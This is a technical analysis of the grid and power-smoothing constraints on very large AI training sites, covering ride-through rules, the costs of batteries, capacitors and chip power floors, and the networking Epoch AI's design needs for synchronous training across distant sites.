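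Losing the same amount of load raises frequency much less on a larger grid. Frequency rose above 60 Hz by about 0.15 Hz for each gigawatt lost at Odessa, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 Hz in the Virginia events of 2024 and 2026. By this measure, the Eastern grid could survive a much larger loss than Texas. Voltage depends on local conditions, though, and the second wave in 2026 suggests that it could become the tighter limit there. No maximum load loss for PJM appears to be public.

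### Staying connected through a dip

A site with good ride-through stays connected during a brief disturbance or resumes its demand soon afterwards. If an entire 10 GW campus rode through a fault, it would add nothing to the load loss, so good ride-through could remove the cap rather than just raise it.

Some sites may only need new settings, such as removing the dip counters. Others would need new firmware from the UPS manufacturer or a design change that takes years, and some installed equipment cannot ride through dips at all, according to the commentary in POWER Magazine. Owners also have to show that their sites can ride through. If a site's settings are uncertain, ERCOT advises planners to assume that it trips when voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not recover during the simulation. Every dip in the July 2024 event would have tripped a site modelled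 this way.

The share of demand that a site drops varies widely in practice. Mughees and colleagues list 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which cryptocurrency facilities dropped more than 100 MW. The facilities shed between 17% and 95% of their previous demand, so an operator cannot safely assume that the same share of a campus will stay on as last time.

According to a PJM presentation (2026) of NERC's lessons from such losses, the improvements it lists are unlikely to address faults involving several phases of a line. Those lessons come from cryptocurrency mines and may not apply to a purpose-built training site. But the July 2026 fault was between two phases, so a developer would need to test for that kind of fault.

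New rules will take time to reach all the equipment. The Texas requirements that took effect in August exempt most existing computational loads and those due to connect soon. PJM's September proposal also covers existing facilities and includes a transition plan for adjusting their settings. PJM filed ride-through provisions with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted a separate proposal that month. In August, Wharton said the first phase of NERC's standards would not set minimum ride-through requirements. He expected those in 2027.

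Grid-side measures seem to help less. Huang concludes that transmission upgrades would not be effective for most of the events ERCOT tested, and that paying generators or other resources to cut output very quickly would not solve the problem either. The remaining options are ride-through at the site or a limit on how much load operates there.

### Dividing a campus into blocks

A developer can also divide a campus into blocks, each with its own transformers, lines and protection, so that no single failure cuts off all of them. A 5 GW site could satisfy the 1,000 MW rule this way. The rule therefore limits the size of each electrical connection and adds to the cost of a large campus, but does not stop the campus from growing.

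Separate connections do little to stop blocks on one campus from disconnecting together during a voltage dip. The dip is nearly the same at every block, so they will all disconnect if their UPS settings are alike. The 60 load points that disconnected in Virginia were in different buildings and at different substations. Dividing a campus would help only if the blocks rode through the dip, or at least responded to it differently from one another.

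Synchronous training can also spread a loss of demand from one block to the others. If one of five 1 GW blocks loses its supply and its chips have no backup power, the whole job stalls and the chips in the other four blocks soon run out of work. If demand in those blocks falls by 38–48%, as in the earlier estimate for a pause in training, the campus loses 2.5 to 2.9 GW instead of 1 GW. With ten blocks, the loss would be 4.4 to 5.3 GW, well above the Texas threshold, even though the electrical separation between blocks worked as designed. Backup power for the chips, or equipment that holds up demand in the remaining blocks, would avoid most of this loss.

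### Sites that trip together

One fault can cause a voltage dip at several customers' sites, so the 3,200 MW threshold would apply to the combined load of all the customers it can disconnect. In *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update*, Cheng and Huang (2026) identify four groups of large loads in Texas that could each lose more than 3,200 MW, two in West Texas and two in the north of the state. The assessment models every load at its full approved capacity. None of the groups currently operates above the threshold, so the results show what could happen as demand at the sites grows.

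ERCOT may restrict a group's operation if the group's consumption approaches 3,200 MW. New loads must also pass a quarterly stability assessment before connecting. According to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), a load that could push losses above the threshold may connect only once a suitable operating limit is in place.

A modest site can therefore reach the limit in a crowded area. If nearby sites that cannot ride through a certain fault already draw 2.5 GW, a new site that also cannot ride through it can draw only 700 MW. A site that rides through the fault could be much larger. Existing loads that are exempt from the new requirements leave less room for later sites, unless the owners of those loads upgrade them to ride through faults.

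For the same reason, splitting a 5 GW campus into five neighbouring sites would not reduce the load lost in a voltage dip. The sites would have to be far enough apart on the network that one fault could not disconnect too many of them. In July 2026, a single fault led to losses in both the Loudoun and Prince William County clusters, which have peak demands of about 4.2 and 2.2 GW. A developer who splits a training run to avoid this limit has to choose sites by how voltage dips spread between them, and putting them in different counties may not be enough.

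## What it costs to smooth the swings at one site

A developer can steady a site's demand without changing how the model trains. The chips can burn extra power during pauses so demand never falls far, or storage can absorb the surplus during pauses and return it when the chips compute again. Burning power wastes electricity and sometimes slows the job, while storage costs money up front. Large sites can use both. Oracle, a cloud provider, says it combines capacitors, energy storage, chip controls and software to manage power at gigawatt scale.

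### Filler computation

Filler computation is dummy work that a GPU does whenever the training job leaves it idle. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a version that runs as a second program on each GPU. Firefly checks the GPU's activity every millisecond, multiplies matrices when activity falls below a set level, and yields when training resumes. It could push power up to the GPU's rated maximum, so in principle it can completely fill the drop in power during a pause.

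Firefly slowed training by less than 5%. Its filler competes with the training job for memory and arithmetic units, and can be slow to release them. The chip's counters don't show which program is using it, so Firefly has to stop periodically to check whether the training job has resumed. The monitoring also uses a considerable number of CPU cores. If the filler crashes, the training program on the same chip can also crash, which would stall the whole run in synchronous training.

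The filler could be useful work from a second job, but the chip would then have to save and restore that job's state at each pause, which delays the smoothing and slows the training.

Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a faster way to tell when a chip is idle. A small program keeps sending the GPU nearly empty tasks and times how long each takes to finish. The filler starts when the tasks finish quickly, because the chip is then idle, and stops when they slow down, a sign that the filler is interfering with real work. Each reading averages many tasks. In Oracle's example of 100 tasks, each capped at 25 microseconds, a reading takes at most 2.5 milliseconds and the filler reacts within about 5 milliseconds.

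Oracle's method needs a dedicated CPU thread for each GPU and separate calibration for each type of machine. Oracle reports minimal loss of training speed but gives no figure, and its published demonstration uses a synthetic workload.

Slowing down training is expensive because chips cost far more than the power they use. Jensen and colleagues cite an estimate of $3.7 million for a rack of GB200 chips, NVIDIA's successor to the H100. At about 132 kW per rack, 1 GW of racks would cost $28 billion, or $5.6 billion a year over a typical chip life of five years. A 5% slowdown would therefore waste up to $280 million a year. Oracle also considers a 5% slowdown too expensive for a run that lasts hundreds of days.

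### Power floors in the chip

The GB200 can also keep its power draw up without a filler program. The operator sets how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum level, and how long the chip stays at that minimum after its work ends. Hardware counters trigger the minimum, so the chip responds quickly, and a cloud provider can set the minimum without access to the customer's training job.

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real GB200 chips with a simple square-wave load and a floor at 65% of rated power. To estimate how much extra energy a training job would use, they simulated a 90% floor on the power trace they had recorded from H100 racks, and energy use rose by 10.5%.

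This overhead is small only when the chips spend little of each step waiting. For a chip that draws 700 W when computing and 100 W when idle, a 90% power floor adds 530 W during every pause. If pauses take up 12% of the time, energy use rises by about 10%, close to the simulated result. At 20% of the time it rises by 18%, and at half the time by 66%.

A 10.5% overhead adds 0.92 TWh a year at a site that would otherwise average 1 GW. That costs $46 million at $50 per MWh, or $92 million at the $100 per MWh that Jensen and colleagues use. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) also estimates that dummy work costs a gigawatt site tens of millions of dollars a year.

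The power floor fills the troughs in demand without raising the peak, so the developer pays for more energy but does not need a larger grid connection. This may be worth the expense where grid capacity is scarce but electricity is affordable.

However, the floor can't make demand flat. On the GB200, the floor can be at most 90% of rated power, and the chip can overshoot its rating by 10% for around 50 milliseconds. Its power can therefore still vary by at least 20% of the rating. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that permits a 10 MW swing from a 100 MW job, a limit the floor alone cannot meet. Chips account for a little over half of server power, so the remaining swing at a 1 GW site would be roughly 100 MW, ten times the limit proposed in Texas.

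Small capacitors could supply the extra power during overshoots, since an additional 120 W drawn by a 1,200 W chip for 50 milliseconds is only 6 joules. Power would still swing between 90% and 100% of rated power, or by about 50 MW at a 1 GW site. To meet tighter limits, Choukse and colleagues suggest running filler computation on top of the power floor.

The feature's lifespan is disputed. It wears out with use, and the GB200 has a built-in counter that tracks the wear. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the five years of a typical GPU, but they want more data from real training. Oracle says the smoothing features in newer NVIDIA racks last one to two years, depending on use, and does not consider them a long-term solution. If Oracle is right, a developer would need another smoothing method before replacing the chips.

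### How much storage a site needs

Suppose a job's power swings by ΔP, each step lasts T seconds, and the chips compute for a share d of the step. Storage that holds the site's demand at its average needs a usable energy of

E = d × (1 − d) × ΔP × T.

It must absorb d × ΔP during the pause and deliver (1 − d) × ΔP during the computing phase. The larger of these two values sets its power rating.

If a site drawing P megawatts stops suddenly and the grid allows a ramp of only R megawatts per second, storage must absorb a surplus that shrinks steadily to zero over P/R seconds. The energy absorbed is P² / (2R). The table applies both formulas to a 1 GW site.

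| Event | Energy | Power rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 MW swing every 2 s, with 1 s pauses | 69 kWh | 250 MW |
| 500 MW swing every 4 s, with 0.65 s pauses | 76 kWh | 419 MW |
| 500 MW fall for a 2-minute checkpoint every 15 minutes | 14 MWh | 433 MW |
| Stop from 1 GW, ramped down at 10 MW per second | 14 MWh | 1,000 MW |
| Stop from 1 GW, ramped down at 10 MW per minute | 833 MWh | 1,000 MW |

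Smoothing the swings from training steps takes a lot of power but very little energy. A battery that can run at 250 MW for two hours holds 500 MWh, over 7,000 times the energy of a two-second swing. But it would have to charge and discharge nearly 16 million times a year, so durability matters far more than capacity. Training stops rarely, but smoothing a stop can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as smoothing a swing.

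A technology can therefore suit one task but not the other. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) prices superconducting magnetic storage, which keeps energy in the magnetic field of a very cold coil, at $85,000 to $125,000 per megajoule for the storage and $150 to $250 per kW for the power conversion. At these prices, equipment for the two-second swing would cost $59 million to $94 million. For the stop at 10 MW per second, the storage alone would cost over $4 billion.

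Buying storage to handle stops usually makes little sense, because the chips can burn power to bring demand down gradually. Even at a ramp-down rate of 10 MW per minute, the 833 MWh burned would cost only about $42,000 at $50 per MWh. Choukse and colleagues recommend using storage for the regular swings, and chip controls for ramps and for when storage runs out.

Starts are a bigger expense. A 1 GW site that ramps up at 10 MW per minute loses the equivalent of 50 minutes of full computing before it reaches full power. If its racks cost $28 billion and last five years, that lost time is worth about $530,000. After a failure, it is much cheaper to keep the chips burning power while operators restart the job, at about $8,000 for ten minutes at 1 GW, than to ramp down and up again.

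Burning extra power to smooth the swings works only while the chips are running. If a grid disturbance makes the site disconnect itself, nothing the chips do will affect the grid.

### Capacitors in newer NVIDIA racks

NVIDIA has started to build energy storage into its racks. *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a power supply with 65 joules of capacitor storage per GPU, which takes up about half of the supply's volume. The capacitors charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. At the start of a job, a power cap limits how fast demand rises. When the work stops, a burner mode keeps power draw high, then lowers it gradually if the job does not resume.

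NVIDIA measured a power shelf in a GB200 rack that was training a language model and found that the new supply reduced peak demand by 30% and removed most of the rapid fluctuations. Unlike a power floor, storage lowers the peak, so an operator can fit more racks behind the same grid connection. But the capacitors store only 65 joules per GPU, so they fill up in 65 milliseconds if a GPU's share of rack power falls by 1 kW. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the capacitors handle only transients of up to about 60 milliseconds.

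The next generation, Vera Rubin, stores about six times as much energy, or 400 joules per GPU. The GPUs also adjust their power based on how full the capacitors are. NVIDIA says this lowers peak current by up to 25% and eliminates the need for massive battery packs.

The storage figure alone does not support NVIDIA's claim that a Rubin site can do without large batteries. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots 5 MW to 1,152 GPUs, which gives 230,400 GPUs at a 1 GW site. Their capacitors would hold 92 megajoules, or about 26 kWh. The 500 MW swing with a two-second period needs 69 kWh, so the capacitors could fully flatten a swing of that size only if its period were below about 0.74 seconds. For slower swings, the chips would have to burn power during the rest of each pause, or the site would need other storage. NVIDIA may well be right, but burning power during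 pauses would move part of the cost to the electricity bill. NVIDIA gives no measurement from a whole site.

### EasyRider and the active filter

EasyRider, the rack prototype that Jensen and colleagues presented in April 2026, combines a filter with a battery. The filter, made of capacitors and coils, removes fluctuations above about 4 Hz. For slower ones, sensors detect a change in the rack's power, and the electronics offset it with current to or from the battery, then gradually reduce that current. The smoothing does not depend on software. A separate program only makes small corrections to keep the battery about half full, so that it can always charge or discharge.

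Jensen and colleagues tested the 10 kW, 400 V prototype with Choukse and colleagues' published trace and with power readings from an old server with two Titan X GPUs, on which they trained a 125-million-parameter model. They required power to change by no more than 10% of the rack's rating per second and fluctuations above 2 Hz to stay below 0.01% on the paper's normalised scale. The prototype met both limits, including when the job ended abruptly.

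EasyRider used 19% less energy than filler computation in a comparison on the Titan X server. Jensen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the energy the filler method used during a warm-up of about 41 seconds. The figure therefore probably overstates the saving in a job that lasts months, where the warm-up would hardly affect total energy use.

*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, September 2026) describes the circuit. Two 5 kW converters hold the rack's voltage constant, while four smaller channels, switching in turn, move current in and out of the battery. In a laboratory test with a programmable load, the measured power closely followed that of a simple mathematical filter and never changed by more than 10% of the rating per second. The paper also scales a power trace from H100 chips to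 a 40 MW cluster. In the scaled trace, a fault made power fall at 193.7 MW per second, and calculations showed that the filter would limit this to 2 MW per second.

The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt, according to both papers. At that rate, the parts would cost less than 1.25% of the estimated price of a GB200 rack, and $350 million for 1 GW. Mass production should make the parts cheaper, but these figures leave out assembly, installation and profit.

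The prototype's battery holds 7.4 kWh, but the largest swing it has to buffer, a fall of 80%, takes only about 22 Wh. The battery is this large mainly because it must supply enough power, and the designers made it bigger than even that requires. The extra capacity helps it last. At the average current for the measured H100 trace, the battery would take 20 hours to drain, and an ageing model predicts about 60 years before its capacity falls to 80%. At the average current for a trace with deeper and more frequent swings, it would drain in about four hours, and its predicted life falls to about a decade. These lifetimes are model results, and the September paper says battery lifetime still needs further experiments.

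The tested ramp limit of 10% per second is also loose for a large site, since it allows a 1 GW site to ramp by 100 MW per second. For a fast square wave, this kind of filter leaves a swing of about ΔP × ω × T / 4, where ΔP is the original swing, T is its period, and ω is the filter's rate setting, 0.1 per second in the prototype. A 500 MW swing every two seconds would shrink to 25 MW, which still exceeds the proposed Texas limit of 10 MW. Reducing ω to 0.04 per second would meet that limit. This requires changing only one parameter in the control circuit, and the battery has more than enough energy for the slower response.

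### Batteries for a whole site

A developer can instead install large batteries where the site connects to the grid. xAI, now SpaceXAI, chose Tesla's Megapacks for its Colossus cluster in Memphis, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

Jensen and colleagues see three disadvantages to a central battery. The power swings still pass through the site's internal wiring and transformers before they reach it. The developer has to size it for the site's eventual peak, while rack batteries arrive with the racks. And if it fails, the whole site's swings reach the grid, rather than just one rack's. Choukse and colleagues also prefer storage in the rack. The racks' power draw rises and falls together, so a central battery would not benefit from their swings cancelling out.

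Lithium-ion storage also takes about 100 milliseconds to respond, according to *A Phased Development Framework*. If a site's demand fell by 500 MW, the grid would be exposed to the full drop for that long. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) therefore pairs batteries with supercapacitors, which react faster but hold much less energy. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage options, adds that supercapacitors withstand very frequent cycling with little wear. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes a controller that runs such a pair without forecasting the load, but tests it only in simulation.

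The capacitors in Vera Rubin racks could serve the same purpose. At a 1 GW site they could absorb the whole 500 MW drop for about 0.18 seconds, long enough for a battery to respond. They would have to be ready at every pause, and their controls would have to be coordinated with the battery's. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes designing controls for high-performance battery smoothing as an open challenge.

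Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe another use for a site battery, proposed by Tesla. When a UPS disconnects the computers, the battery would charge from the grid so that the load on the grid doesn't drop. To replace a whole site's demand, the battery would need a power rating equal to that demand and enough spare capacity to keep charging until the computers reconnect. A synchronous condenser, a heavy spinning machine that steadies the grid, would cost only $10 million to $20 million for a 1 GW site. But in the ERCOT modelling that Ontiveros and colleagues cite, 1.3 to 1.9 GW of load in West Texas would still be at risk of disconnecting even if every data center there had one.

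### The bill for one gigawatt

Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) reports that a complete battery system cost a global average of $117 per kWh in BloombergNEF's 2025 survey, 31% less than a year before. The survey's 2024 prices excluded construction work and grid connection, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Behind the numbers*, and the 2025 figure presumably does too. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use older figures from the investment bank Lazard, which put the cost of a 100 MW battery with two hours of storage at $38 million to $80 million.

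The table compares the methods at a 1 GW site. Costs include electricity and lost computing over five years but exclude financing. The last column shows each cost as a share of the $28 billion for racks alone. Shares of the total capital cost, which also includes buildings, cooling and power equipment, would be smaller.

| Method | Cost over five years | Share of rack cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chip power floor, 10.5% more energy | $230 million | 0.8% |
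| Filler computation, if training slows by 5% | $1,400 million plus energy | over 5% |
| Rack batteries at EasyRider's parts cost | $350 million | 1.25% |
| Site battery, 250 MW for two hours, 2025 price | $59 million | 0.2% |
| Site battery, 1 GW for two hours, 2025 price | $234 million | 0.8% |
| Site battery, 1 GW for two hours, Lazard's 2024 range | $380–800 million | 1.4–2.9% |

The 250 MW battery is the cheapest option, but it covers only the two-second swing with equal phases. The four-second step with short pauses needs 419 MW, which raises the cost to about $98 million. Wear could raise the cost further. A 250 MW battery with two hours of storage, smoothing the two-second swing, would run constantly at a rate that could drain it in two hours. That is roughly twice the rate in the harsher EasyRider trace. If the battery's life shortened in proportion, it would last about five years,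 similar to the chips. A larger battery would wear more slowly, which is a good reason not to buy the smallest one.

Storage also loses some energy each time it charges and discharges. For the two-second swing, the battery takes in an average of 125 MW. If it lost 10% of that, the site would use an extra 0.11 TWh a year, costing about $5.5 million. A 90% power floor would be a poor way to smooth the same swing, because the chips would burn extra power half the time.

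Storage may pay for itself where grid capacity is the tighter constraint. Flattening the two-second swing lowers the site's peak demand by 250 MW, which the developer could use for more chips. With 0.65-second pauses in a four-second step, the peak falls by only about 80 MW because average demand is already close to the peak.

Except for a 5% slowdown, these costs are all far below the price of the chips' computing time. A developer who can choose between a power floor and storage would probably pay roughly 1% to 3% more for the racks and their operation, which would rarely be a reason to build a smaller site.

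### Whether the cost per megawatt rises with site size

Most of these costs rise in proportion to the site's size. A 5 GW site needs five times the chips, electricity, rack batteries and power rating of a 1 GW site, so the cost per megawatt stays the same. A limit fixed in megawatts changes two parts of this calculation.

Under a fixed ramp limit, stops and starts are more expensive per megawatt at larger sites, because the energy in a ramp grows with the square of the site's demand. With a limit of 10 MW per minute, a 5 GW site would take more than eight hours to ramp down and would need 20.8 GWh of storage to avoid burning power. That storage would cost $2.4 billion, or 1.7% of the racks' price, compared with 0.35% at 1 GW. Burning the energy instead would cost about $1 million per stop, but each start from idle would waste computing time worth about $13 million. Such a limit would push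 developers to keep very large sites running almost continuously, but it would be unlikely to stop them from building the sites, because full stops and starts are rare.

Larger sites also need more precise smoothing. With a 10 MW limit and swings equal to half of demand, the filter setting ω would have to fall from 0.04 per second at 1 GW to 0.008 at 5 GW. The energy needed to buffer a full swing would rise 25-fold, from 3.5 MWh for a 0.5 GW fall to 87 MWh for a 2.5 GW fall. But the 5 GW site would already have a two-hour, 1.25 GW battery for steady swings, which holds 2,500 MWh, so the stricter setting would add almost nothing to the cost of energy capacity.

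The cost of accuracy is harder to estimate. Random errors across tens of thousands of racks would largely cancel, but errors common to all of them, such as the same control delay or a badly calibrated sensor model, would add up. The EasyRider tests give little evidence of whether a 5 GW campus could keep its swings within a 10 MW limit, which is 0.2% of its power. If it could not, the limit would cap the site's size however cheap the batteries were.

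## Running one synchronous job across distant sites

A developer who cannot enlarge a site any further can add chips at other sites and train the same model on all of them. The run can stay synchronous, but the data exchanged at the end of each step then has to travel hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and the chips may have to wait for it.

### Each site takes a share of the batch

The usual method is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and computes gradients on its share of the batch, and an all-reduce across the sites keeps the copies identical. Apart from rounding errors, the result is the same as training at a single site. The sites can differ in size. Epoch AI proposes giving each one a share of the batch proportional to its computing power, so that they all finish at about the same time.

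NVIDIA describes a three-stage all-reduce that limits traffic on the long-distance links between sites. First, the chips within a site add up their gradients, and each chip keeps the site's total for one slice of the model. Each chip then exchanges that total with the chips that hold the same slice at other sites. Finally, the chips within each site share the combined slices with one another. Between two sites, only about one copy of the gradient has to travel in each direction, however many chips each site has. If every chip instead exchanged its gradients directly with chips at other sites, much of the same information would cross the links many times.

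### Why the model itself usually stays inside a site

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers also have to divide it. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of each layer among several chips. Expert parallelism places the specialised blocks of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips, and each piece of text passes through only a few of those blocks. Context parallelism splits a long text among chips. All three require chips to exchange data within layers, and the next calculation often cannot start until the data arrive. If a 100-layer model needed just one exchange per layer on the forward pass and one on the backward pass, a 10 ms delay per exchange would add two seconds to every training step.

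These methods also need far more bandwidth than a long-distance link can provide. Microsoft's figures are 1,800 gigabytes per second for each GPU within a rack and 100 gigabytes per second between racks. The 6-petabit link in Epoch AI's design, described below, would provide less than 5 gigabytes per second for each GPU at an average site.

Pipeline parallelism is the exception. It gives each site a group of consecutive layers, and a site sends data only when a calculation passes from its last layer to the next site's first. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of a 405-billion-parameter model split between two data centers. Pipeline parallelism was up to three times as fast as data parallelism over a link of 4 gigabytes per second, but the advantage became negligible above 1,024 gigabytes per second. Delays of 4 to 128 ms made little difference to either method,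 because each computing stage took about 109 ms.

Epoch AI's design has over 700 times that upper bandwidth, for a model about 180 times as large, so pipeline parallelism would probably offer little advantage there. Larger batches also weaken its advantage, because it sends data for every piece of text in the batch, while the size of the gradient depends only on the model.

Some experiments have used pipelines between data centers. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports one on Huawei chips that cut the share of time lost to pipeline gaps by up to 79%. But each site in a pipeline holds only part of the model, so losing one site stops the run, whereas with data parallelism every remaining site still has a full copy.

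### The timing condition

The time for one exchange has two parts:

exchange time = D + V / B

D is the delay due to distance. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass fiber, so 1,000 km adds 5 ms each way. V is the volume of data a link must carry, and B is the link's bandwidth. If each gradient value takes 16 bits, V is roughly 16 bits times the number of model parameters.

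Epoch AI calculates that a 10-gigabit-per-second business internet connection with a 100 ms delay could exchange the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in about a second, but would take about nine minutes for a 340-billion-parameter model. A large synchronous run therefore needs dedicated fiber.

The chips wait only for the part of the exchange that does not overlap with computing. Gradients for the model's last layers are ready first, so the sites can start exchanging those while the chips work back through the earlier layers. NVIDIA's software overlaps the two by cutting the exchange into chunks. With good overlap, the exchange only needs to end soon after the computing does, whereas it would otherwise have to be short compared with the step.

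### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI applied this condition to a hypothetical 10 GW training run. The design puts data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and links them in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber. The sites would hold 3.7 million GPUs in 51,000 GB200 racks. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, about 100 times as many as it took to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest run to date.

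The model would have 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion would be active for each token, a word or part of a word. It would train on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expects much of the computing at such a cluster to go to work that is easier to divide, and treats a run of this kind as the worst case. The timing follows in five steps:

1. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run needs about 1.8 million steps.
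2. To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI rounds this to 5 seconds and allows 250 ms for the exchange, or 5%.
3. The gradient contains 72 trillion values of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link of 6 petabits per second needs about 190 ms to send it.
4. The 4,800 km of fiber adds 24 ms. Switching equipment adds about 28 microseconds at each site, which hardly matters.
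5. The exchange takes about 220 ms in total, so a run of 100 days becomes at most five days longer.

The calculation assumes that the sites use the ring efficiently, dividing the gradient into 23 pieces. For each piece, partial sums travel from both directions to one site, which adds them up and sends the total back both ways. Each link then carries slightly less than one full gradient in each direction.

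The bandwidth is 30 times that of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the servers could handle it. Epoch AI calculates that the racks at the smallest site have enough network ports for about 44 petabits per second, while the two links to neighbouring sites need 12.

### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates the cost of the network at $410 million, with $290 million for the fiber and its installation and $120 million for switches. This total excludes the largest cost, which is the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light for the long-distance fiber.

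A link of 6 petabits per second needs 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second each. Each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so the 23 links need 345,000 transceivers. The market research firm Cignal AI (2025) forecast that over 200,000 long-distance transceivers of this speed would ship in 2026, for over $1 billion, which implies a price of about $5,000 each. At that price, the 345,000 transceivers would cost about $1.7 billion.

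The switch count also looks low. Epoch AI divides the bandwidth of a site's two long-distance links by the capacity of one switch, which assumes that every port carries traffic between sites. But the same data must also pass between the switches and the site's own servers. If half the ports connect to those servers, the number of switches doubles.

Light weakens as it travels, so a long route also needs amplifiers. Operators usually place amplifier buildings 80 to 100 km apart, according to Meta (2025). Epoch AI mentions amplifiers only in a note and estimates that they cost $500 to $1,000 per kilometre, or $2.4 million to $4.8 million for the whole ring. A new 622-mile fiber route in Oregon, California and Nevada has 13 amplifier sites, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. At that density, the ring would need about 62. Epoch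 AI's estimate would then leave at most $80,000 per site, which seems much too little for a building, backup power and amplifiers for about 120 pairs of fibers.

The table allows $5 million per amplifier site. This is an assumption rather than a quoted price.

| Item | Epoch AI's total | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fiber and installation | $290 million | $290 million |
| Switches | $120 million | $235 million |
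| Transceivers | – | $1,725 million |
| Amplifier sites | – | $310 million |
| Total | $410 million | $2,560 million |

The corrected total is about six times Epoch AI's figure. But Epoch AI puts the data centers at $90 billion and their racks at another $150 billion, so the network would add only about 1%. Using retail prices would not change this much. EdgeOptic's *400G OpenZR+ Coherent QSFP-DD DCO Transceiver* lists a module of half the speed at 6,703 before tax. If that price is in dollars and each channel uses two modules, the network total would rise to about $5.5 billion, or 2.3% of the cost of the data centers and racks.

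Supply could be a harder problem than cost. The ring needs 345,000 transceivers, more than one and a half times the worldwide shipments that Cignal AI forecast for 2026. But production is growing quickly. Cignal AI (2026) expects revenue from the longer-reach type to rise from about $100 million in 2025 to nearly $1 billion in 2026, and modules twice as fast to become the largest category by 2030. Using the faster modules would halve the number the ring needs.

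Long links could require extra equipment. The average link is about 210 km, but the sites in Georgia and South Carolina are at least 500 km from all the others, so any ring needs two links at least that long. Cisco gives a reach of over 1,000 km for its longer-reach 800-gigabit modules, while Juniper gives a nominal 450 km. If Juniper's figure is more realistic, both links would need either an extra set of transceivers partway or more channels at a lower speed. Adding the extra set to both links would cost about $150 million.

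The fiber looks feasible. The design assumes each fiber pair carries 51 terabits per second. Doiron (2026), an executive at the network supplier Nokia, puts the maximum at nearly 100 when operators use two bands of wavelengths, so the design needs only about one band. According to Data Center Frontier, the fiber company Zayo is building or expanding about 8,000 miles of routes for AI sites, more than two and a half times the length of the ring.

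Space for amplifiers along the route is less certain. An industry speaker quoted by the Fiber Broadband Association says the size of amplifier buildings limits how much fiber they can serve, because the electronics need space and power. An existing route may therefore have enough fiber for the design but too little room for the amplifiers.

The lost computing time could cost more than the network. If the $150 billion of racks last five years, a 4.5% delay wastes about $1.4 billion of computing time a year. Doubling the bandwidth would require roughly $2.3 billion of extra equipment, but it would reduce the delay to 2.5% and save about $3 billion of computing time over five years. If most of the exchange overlapped with computing, the developer could buy less network equipment instead. At 1 petabit per second, an exchange would take about 1.2 seconds of a 4.8-second step, and the transceivers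 would cost about $290 million.

### Shorter steps, smaller batches and faster chips

The 5% limit depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, more than 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used to train V3. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but above a certain size the improvement is too small to justify the extra computing. Epoch AI bases this size on a 2025 finding by Bergsma and colleagues that it grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. The value for 2,000 trillion tokens is an extrapolation well beyond current practice.

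The table changes one assumption at a time and allows no overlap between exchange and computing.

| Change to the design | Step | Exchange | Added time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.75 s | 216 ms | 4.5% |
| Batch of 550 million tokens | 2.4 s | 216 ms | 9.1% |
| Batch of 135 million tokens | 0.58 s | 216 ms | 37% |
| Chips four times as fast | 1.2 s | 216 ms | 18% |
| Twice the parameters, total and active | 9.5 s | 408 ms | 4.3% |
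| Twice the total parameters, same number active | 4.75 s | 408 ms | 8.6% |
| Ring of 9,600 km | 4.75 s | 240 ms | 5.1% |
| Links at 70% of rated bandwidth | 4.75 s | 298 ms | 6.3% |

Batch size matters most. The square-root rule implies that a run on 30 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, would have a useful batch size of only 135 million tokens. A developer with that much data would lose over a third more time on this cluster unless it overlapped the exchange with computing.

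Model size alone hardly changes the share of time spent exchanging gradients, because doubling all the parameters doubles both the gradient and the computing in each step. Adding inactive parameters to a mixture-of-experts model raises that share, because they enlarge the gradient without adding to the computing.

Faster chips shorten each training step but not the time needed to exchange data between sites, so bandwidth has to grow with computing power. Epoch AI expects a real 10 GW cluster to use better chips than the GB200. If those chips were four times as fast and nothing else changed, the network would need about 24 petabits per second to keep data transfer at the same share of each step, and the transceivers would cost about $6.9 billion at current prices.

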